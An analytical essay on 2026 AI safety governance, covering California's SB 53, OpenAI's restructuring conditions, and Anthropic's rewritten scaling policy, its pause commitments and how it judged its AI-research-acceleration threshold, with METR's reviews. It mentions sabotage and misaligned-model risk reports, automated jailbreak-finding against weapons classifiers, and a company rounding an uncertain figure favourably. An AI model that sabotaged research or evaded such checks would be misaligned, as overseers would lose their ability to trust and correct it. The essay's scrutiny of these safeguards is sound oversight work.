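A lawyer advising an AI company would probably tell it to promise less. Vague statements are hard to prove false, and American courts often dismiss investors' claims over general statements of good intent. A specific commitment, such as a pass mark of 40%, gives a plaintiff something definite to use. Many companies learned this from privacy law and wrote privacy policies that permitted nearly everything.

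The fine in SB 53 is too small to do much to push developers toward vaguer promises. Suppose a precise promise is worth $10 million to a developer in trust from customers and staff, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break the promise and have to pay. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the promise is still well worth making. If a breach could also lead to a $2 billion claim from shareholders, the expected cost rises to about $400 million, and the developer should choose vaguer words.

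Anthropic says it meets its statutory duties through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it keeps voluntary. A decent argument for this is that a company can experiment with ambitious commitments in a voluntary document, and might drop them if every slip risked a lawsuit. The drawback is that SB 53 does not require Anthropic to follow the text that most people read and cite.

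SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so it can still apply to the separate voluntary policy. If Anthropic broke that policy, the breach alone might not violate SB 53, but claiming to have kept the policy could.

It is hard to tell how much liability has already led companies to weaken their promises. Anthropic dropped its core promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But it cited competition and the lack of wider regulation, which would have existed without the law. Companies had been loosening their frameworks since 2024, before any of these laws applied. The European approach limits the problem because companies can't respond to liability by removing material that the regulator expects their frameworks to contain.

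### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general have additional power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets, could have gone to court to stop this but agreed not to, on conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the conditions as concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized".

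The most important condition lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must also put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

OpenAI can't get around the committee's power to halt releases by finding an ambiguity or raising a number, as it could with a written threshold. The power also doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the right test. But the committee breaks no promise if it never uses the power, and it has stopped no release that is publicly known.

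The committee's independence is also limited. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required OpenAI to add, within a year, one director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics gave OpenAI credit for little more than meeting the minimum, which seems about right, although Christiano is a more independent-minded choice than the agreement required.

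### SB 53 after its first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. According to the guide, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. Lawmakers also learn more about the risks before they commit to stricter rules. New York and Illinois have already copied much of this approach.

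So far California has trusted developers more than it has checked their claims. The Carnegie report treats basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It recommends building the state's capacity to assess models and ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state's first anonymized summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

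California passed two laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to accept an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. A company that volunteers for an audit under SB 813 can cite the audit in court if someone later sues over harm, though it isn't conclusive.

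Good auditors may also be scarce, and the state will have to compete for experts with the companies it is supposed to check. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

On 18 November, Newsom's administration proposed going well beyond SB 53. Under the recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The federal government, by contrast, was relying on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

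Most of the California proposals would need new legislation, and Moses expects federal opposition to any binding safety requirement. If the proposals became law, developers could no longer weaken their frameworks below the state's minimum. State officials would have to decide how much danger is acceptable and revise that limit often enough to keep up with the models.

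## 2026: promises to pause are withdrawn or weakened

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to rewrite it. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the central promise to stop training or releasing models that Anthropic couldn't make safe enough. Anthropic replaced it with public goals, regular risk reports, and a promise to wait in two situations that may never arise.

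### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced version 2.2 and dropped its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also dropped Anthropic's promises to write procedures for pausing training, practice them in exercises, and warn people inside the company that pauses might happen.

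| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if the required security isn't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A model that may have crossed a threshold | Treat it as having crossed | Discuss the question in a Risk Report |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry |
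| When to assess models | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when a much more capable model comes out |
| Going ahead because rivals are careless | Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board and trust must both approve |
| Telling the US government | Required if a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | No such duty |

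The old policy had a single list of required safeguards. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even governments couldn't steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, and tests of how its models behave. It explains that it alone can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

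Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. However, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which it had listed as a capability to investigate. It gave no reason. Dropping cyberattacks was oddly timed, because by April its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software.

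The Risk Reports add substantive requirements. Anthropic must estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and disclose where its practice has departed from the previous report. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

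Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before going ahead, but version 3.0 allows it to go ahead even if it concludes and publishes that the risk is high.

### When Anthropic still has to wait

In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

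- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

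If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. If Anthropic has three close rivals, and an independent 70% chance for each that it could get strong evidence that the rival's safety measures are good, the chance of getting it for all three is only 34%. With five rivals, the chance is 17%.

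The burden of proof has also moved. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards if it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic now doesn't have to wait if it can't tell whether its rivals are careful.

The two delay commitments also don't cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI research this much. Anthropic has still promised protections for such models, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't provide them.

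In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. The statement is reassuring about its intentions but adds no commitment, since any company is free to pause.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause could make the world more dangerous. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI system, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% if the careful one is first and 6% if the careless one is. The overall risk is then 4%. If the careful company pauses and its chance of being first falls to 10%, the overall risk rises to 5.6%.

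A pause might still be worthwhile if it shocked governments or rivals into acting. If their response would halve the risk, the pause would need at least a 57% chance of provoking it. If the careless company's figure were 3% instead of 6%, a 28% chance would be enough. The argument against pausing is therefore much stronger for a company that is far more careful than its rivals. Anthropic may be such a company, but most AI developers probably think they are too.

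Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led the development of version 3.0, doubts that a pause would prompt much of a response. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. If it paused then, he thinks, people would believe it was giving a false alarm, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

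Anthropic's experience with biology supports him. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

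Crossing the higher thresholds would have required security against governments, and RAND, a think tank, describes the strongest form of such security as "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to be ready by then without something like a pause that might last for years. Everyone assessing a model would have known that honestly reporting dangerous capabilities could do the company enormous damage, which created the pressure he described to declare that its models had none. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

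Less depends on Risk Reports than on the old assessments. This makes it easier for Anthropic to admit what it doesn't know, so the reports may well be more candid, but it also means they will constrain Anthropic less.

Finally, Karnofsky points out that the policy was always revisable. The board could change it, and since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was dangerously careless. He accepts that many people still thought the company had firmly bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonorable.

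### The case against

The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, so a promise withdrawn for that reason hasn't bound anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. He complains that although Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathizes with companies that find it hard to know every red line in advance, but thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't name any.

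Some people may also have joined Anthropic, or thought regulation less urgent, because of the promise, and they can't easily undo that. GovAI reports that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments, and it faults Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic removed its promise to pause shortly before it expected the promise to bind, though no model had yet triggered it. On 10 February, the company judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security and a written argument about the risks of a misaligned model, but only higher thresholds could have forced a pause. Karnofsky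 had been arguing for the change for about a year, which counts against the idea that Anthropic rewrote the policy to get one model through.

The argument from competition was also about the future. Anthropic feared pausing while others pressed on without strong safeguards, but acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and used the footnote if it did. Karnofsky replies that abandoning the promise at the last possible moment would have taught other companies that such commitments disappear as soon as they become inconvenient. He also thinks staff would have struggled to work toward two incompatible plans. These are sensible points, but other companies could draw much the same lesson from a promise dropped a year or two before it becomes inconvenient.

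GovAI's two writers began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They were less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to do so. This is a fair reason to think that little was lost, but it also reflects poorly on the old policy. They value the Risk Reports and the new public goals, but think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve models above a certain capability. Either promise would have been fairly easy to adopt, and much easier to check than the quality of an argument.

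### Whether it was a revision or a breach

Anthropic changed the policy openly, through the procedure that the policy itself laid down, and gave its reasons at length. As far as anyone has shown, it had not trained or released a model that version 2.2 prohibited, so it did not break the promise in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic could have been more open about the change to its promise to pause. Its announcement of version 3.0 mentioned "more realistic unilateral commitments" but not pausing, so a reader who didn't know the old policy could have missed the biggest change. The policy's changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Anthropic had also promised in version 2.2 to publish any changes before they took effect. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect, which the new text explicitly allows.

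People who call the change a betrayal and people who call it honest mostly agree about these facts, but disagree about what Anthropic had promised. If it had promised to pause, then the right to amend the policy was meant for fixing mistakes, and Anthropic abused it by removing the central commitment. If it had promised only to publish its best current plan, then keeping a plan it no longer intended to follow would have been dishonest. The text of version 2.2 supports both readings, since the opening paragraph makes an unqualified commitment and a footnote lets the company out of it. A company that wants credit for such a commitment should probably state the exception in the same paragraph.

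They also disagree about whether the promise had done any good. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better defenses against people seeking help with biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked because everyone in the company knew leadership had publicly committed to the goal. He thinks the threat of a pause added little. If he is right, public goals without a threat should work about as well.

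### How Anthropic graded its own goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a partial test of that idea. It contains dated goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and missing one doesn't delay any model. Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and publishes the verdicts. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can compare each verdict with what Anthropic promised.

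| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Finish the first stage of two such projects | 30 September 2026 (originally 15 May for one of them) | "Broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled as of 8 July |
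| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Build a better way to find jailbreaks than the company's bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak result is the most impressive. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties to find ways around its safeguards, and wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, against each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, which Anthropic doesn't mention in the comparison. The goal was still hard and had a fairly clear test, and Anthropic met it almost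 three months early.

Other goals, such as writing a report and starting a project, were worthwhile but easier, and any reasonably organized company could meet them. After finishing the report on customer data, Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal, an option it had explicitly reserved.

The postponed security project was a small-scale trial of working on isolated computer networks. Anthropic pushed the deadline back four and a half months to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements. It later reported that it had built test environments and listed the controls it would need, but had given little attention to the physical security the trial was supposed to include. The other project, signing its models' outputs, had a September deadline from the start.

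The goal that Anthropic retired concerned the constitution, a public document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company met several parts of the goal. It had also promised to thoroughly test its arguments for its models' good behavior, but admitted that it did so less extensively than intended. It stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. Anthropic was candid about all this, but an outside grader might still have written "partly missed", since the deadline had passed 18 days before the company retired the goal.

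The early evidence moderately supports Karnofsky's view. Anthropic seems to work toward the goals it has announced, and it reports some of its own shortfalls. But none of these goals has yet required it to give up a release or fall behind a competitor, which are the cases the old promise was meant for.

### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. It made some rules stricter and others looser, and it twice rewrote the threshold for AI that automates AI research.

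The most useful change came in version 3.2, on 29 April, which requires Anthropic to get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval when it chooses an outside reviewer for a Risk Report. Anthropic had originally promised only to consult the trust. The trust can now also demand a review that the policy wouldn't otherwise require. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trust still can't block changes to the policy, so the board could take these powers away after consulting it.

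Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model has to be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist through the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon. That requires more of the model, so by itself it will mean fewer models cross the threshold. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. The new threshold is more specific, and Anthropic says it better matches the danger the company has in mind.

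In July, with version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to see complete Risk Reports. It had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 people and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive, but Anthropic had presented wide internal access as a safeguard, because employees could object if the public version left out too much.

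Two hundred readers may be enough to make it likely that someone speaks up about a misleading report. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of speaking up, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If each had only a 0.2% chance, that would fall to 33%, whereas with 2,000 readers it would be 98%. The odds depend heavily on who the 200 are, and the policy lets Anthropic choose them.

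In the same version, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public report and to try to give a brief reason for each, as it had already done in its previous report. It also allowed several outside reviewers to read different sections, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. This makes it easier to find suitable experts, but it could mean that no outsider sees the whole argument.

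Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to include a model it used only internally in a Risk Report if the model posed significantly greater risks of any kind covered by the policy's thresholds. By version 3.4, only risks from misaligned models and automated research counted, so a greater risk of helping someone make biological weapons was no longer enough. Anthropic doesn't spell out in its changelog that it narrowed this requirement.

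### Other companies' promises to pause

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its index of AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute grouped together quite different changes, not all of which followed Anthropic's.

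Anthropic dropped its general commitment and kept a conditional one. OpenAI weakened its promise but kept its rule about halting development at the Critical level, subject to the 2025 clause about careless rivals. It also paused some internal work with Astra a month after the index came out.

Google DeepMind had less to withdraw because its 2024 framework allowed it to take other measures instead of stopping. It loosened its rules on release in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite.

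Meta's 2025 promise to stop was the clearest of the four, but it applied only to a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe. A company that usually trailed its rivals could have kept that promise for years without having to stop.

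## 2026: deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI R&D (research and development) threshold. A model crosses this threshold when it replaces the company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic singles out this ability because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

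The company decides whether it has crossed the threshold. In 2026 it considered the question several times and rewrote the threshold twice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked some of the company's reasoning against private evidence, so outsiders know more than usual about how the company judged itself.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In early February 2026, Anthropic's old policy was still in force. A model would cross the policy's lower threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

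Anthropic had partly prepared for this when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination. Crossing the threshold would have required a written argument about the risks of a misaligned model. By writing the report, Anthropic did much of that work without having to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible approach because Anthropic could no longer test the threshold well.

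Later that month, in its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. It was reasonable to ask staff, who use the model every day and know what the job involves, but they also work for the company whose product they are judging.

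METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because too few people had answered. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 14% of all staff might still say yes. If 100 employees all say no, the figure falls to 3%.

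METR also criticized how Anthropic framed the survey and wanted more finely graded answers. An employee who says that a model can't replace a colleague may think it can do a tenth of the colleague's job or nine-tenths of it. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one.

Anthropic had also made a plain mistake in its summary by counting a question one person left blank as a negative answer. A single answer matters more in a small survey than in a large one, and this mistake presumably made the model look safer.

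METR's broadest objection, unrelated to the survey, was that the report missed part of the danger. Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automated anything. METR recommended that Anthropic publish other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic was going to amend its report, so METR updated its assessment. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not change its verdict on the quality of the argument.

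Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR was the absence of alarming reports from users. A company can't have that evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model to the public.

### What counts as doubled progress

Two weeks after its determination on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold with a single, higher one. It then changed the definition in April and again in July.

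| Version | How a model or the company crosses the threshold | What Anthropic compares progress with |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, 2 April | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that "could lead" to more acceleration | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
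| 3.4, 8 July | The same, except that more acceleration must now seem "likely" | Both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations |

Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the yearly scale-up. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and better methods make training three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two such years would give an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so progress at double the rate would achieve that in one year. An 18-fold scale-up in one year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

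Anthropic also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI helps researchers improve methods twice as fast, so that efficiency rises ninefold instead of threefold, while computing power still grows threefold. The total gain is 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, methods would have to improve three times as fast as usual.

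Ninefold yearly growth is only an example, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. With the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated in 2024, doubled progress would mean a scale-up of about 1,200-fold.

The April version clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, because version 3.0 could be read as referring to researchers' productivity. It also changed the threshold itself. Anthropic added a second way to cross it, which is for AI to replace the company's researchers, and dropped the comparison with 2018 to 2024. People can disagree about how fast AI progressed in those years, but they have already happened. Anthropic now has to estimate how fast AI would be progressing in 2026 without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

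It is unclear whether this made the threshold easier or harder to cross, because that depends on whether progress without AI would now be faster or slower than before 2024. Anthropic says on its public history page that neither of the April updates significantly changed the substance of the policy, but writes in the policy's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

The July version, 3.4, made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose Anthropic's models have never improved by more than 10 points a year on some index without significant help from AI. Chips then become scarce, and the models would improve by only 5 points a year without AI, but AI tools keep the pace at 10. This counts as doubled progress under version 3.1, but version 3.4 also requires double the fastest earlier pace, which would be 20 points a year. Version 3.4 also changed "could lead" to "seems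 likely to lead", which is a stricter condition.

Anthropic explained this change openly and gave a decent reason for it. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI builds still better AI at an increasing rate. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace may stay constant, and people have about as much time to prepare as before. But the slowdown could end. In the example, if chips became plentiful again, progress could jump well above 10 points a year, and Anthropic would have had no warning from its own threshold.

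The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic raised the threshold on 8 July and its next Risk Report assessed the models it had a week later, on 15 July.

### A factor just below two

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report in mid-August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as low but was less sure than before, because its models now got nearly full marks on its best task-based tests. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its own work.

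In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR the private version, and METR's November review revealed the difference between the two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

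METR's criticism seems right. The public statement was true of the central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was even lower. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was fairly sure. If its best guess, after allowing for possible overestimation, had been 1.8 with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true factor was above two would still have been about 25%.

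Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that uncertainty would have counted against the company, but Anthropic crosses the threshold under version 3.4 only if it determines that it has. It can therefore conclude that it hasn't, even if there is a 25% chance that it has.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

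The rest of the August report was more candid. For instance, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had earlier failed to notice. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to start out sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it rather alarming. This candour makes the missing sentence about the factor of two more puzzling. The admission that the factor might exceed two doesn't look like a trade secret, since METR was later able to publish it.

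### How fast Anthropic was really going

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had been given weeks of unusually deep access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it.

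Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Because an index has no natural unit, METR also had to make an assumption about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

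Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make its later speed-up look larger than it was.

In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, researchers who set up experiments 12 times as fast would still have to wait for training runs, and many of the experiments would fail. The April clarification mattered because, if the threshold had meant doubled productivity, employees' own estimates would have put Anthropic far past it.

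### From "may imminently meet" to met

In early November Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A misleading statement in a prospectus could expose the company to claims from investors. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), argued from METR's public findings and the text of the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the unredacted version.

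Cotra compared the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's central estimate was that the company had roughly doubled that pace, or at least its average pace before late 2025. The policy also requires comparing the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI's help, and that test may be harder to pass.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 100 points a year on some index and now gains 200. If AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100, the company would gain 120 a year without it, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. For AI to have doubled the pace, the company would need to be gaining 240.

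This calculation is rough. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period, so the pace without it could be below 120. On these numbers, Anthropic could reasonably have argued in November that it had not yet observed a doubling, and Cotra could reasonably have argued that it had.

Anthropic didn't have to settle that argument, because the policy covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. On 10 November, it declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. METR's assessment came out between the two versions of the prospectus, but Anthropic may have been about to change its mind anyway.

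Acting on a forecast is the right way to use an early warning. A company can measure its pace only after sustaining it for a while, and if progress is accelerating, waiting for that measurement may use up much of the time it has to prepare. Anthropic also declared the threshold met under the stricter July wording, which counts against the suspicion that it had raised the threshold to avoid crossing it.

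But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic should look. Almost any AI company could expect its pace to double eventually, but few would expect that within a week. In August, when one of its indicators implied 1.97, Anthropic could probably have declared the threshold met on the same grounds, unless it expected the pace to stop rising. A set period, such as the next six months, would have left it less room to choose the date.

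On 9 November, Anthropic included METR's separate judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2 in the model's system card (its published safety report). METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It considered the model a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can check. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's declaration a day later, because the company can cross the threshold either by having models that could replace its researchers or by greatly speeding up AI progress, and it relied on the speed-up.

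### What the crossing required

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause, or to have the security against theft by governments that version 2.2 of its policy would have required.

Anthropic's firmest new duty is to get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. It must give reviewers a nearly unredacted copy, and it asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The comments must address whether the reasoning is sound and the redactions are justified.

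METR's reviews show how much this could matter. In May it found that Anthropic had counted a blank answer as a negative one, and in November it pointed out a "not yet" that should have been "roughly". Anthropic arranged both reviews before declaring that it had crossed the threshold, so the new duty mostly makes an existing practice compulsory.

Crossing the threshold also makes Anthropic's two promises to delay relevant, but neither applies automatically, because both depend on what the company knows about its competitors.

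Anthropic's next Risk Report must discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry. Under these demanding standards, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic could still report that it falls short and carry on.

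The policy's wording leaves open whether crossing the AI R&D threshold always triggers the duties of outside review and delay. Those duties apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold. But since April the company has also been able to cross the threshold through its overall pace, which isn't a property of any one model. In November it relied on its expectations of future models, so it could argue that none of its current models was highly capable and that the duty of outside review hadn't yet begun. The promises to delay are slightly broader because they also cover models that Anthropic will "imminently develop".

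Crossing the threshold would have had such minor consequences for Anthropic that it had no obvious need to understate its progress in August to avoid a pause. Perhaps it was worried about how investors, governments or the public would react, or perhaps it rounded an uncertain number in a convenient direction. One argument for version 3.0 was that it would make it easier to answer honestly. By November the answer was more honest, but unfortunately the threshold had also lost most of its influence on what the company did.

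### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

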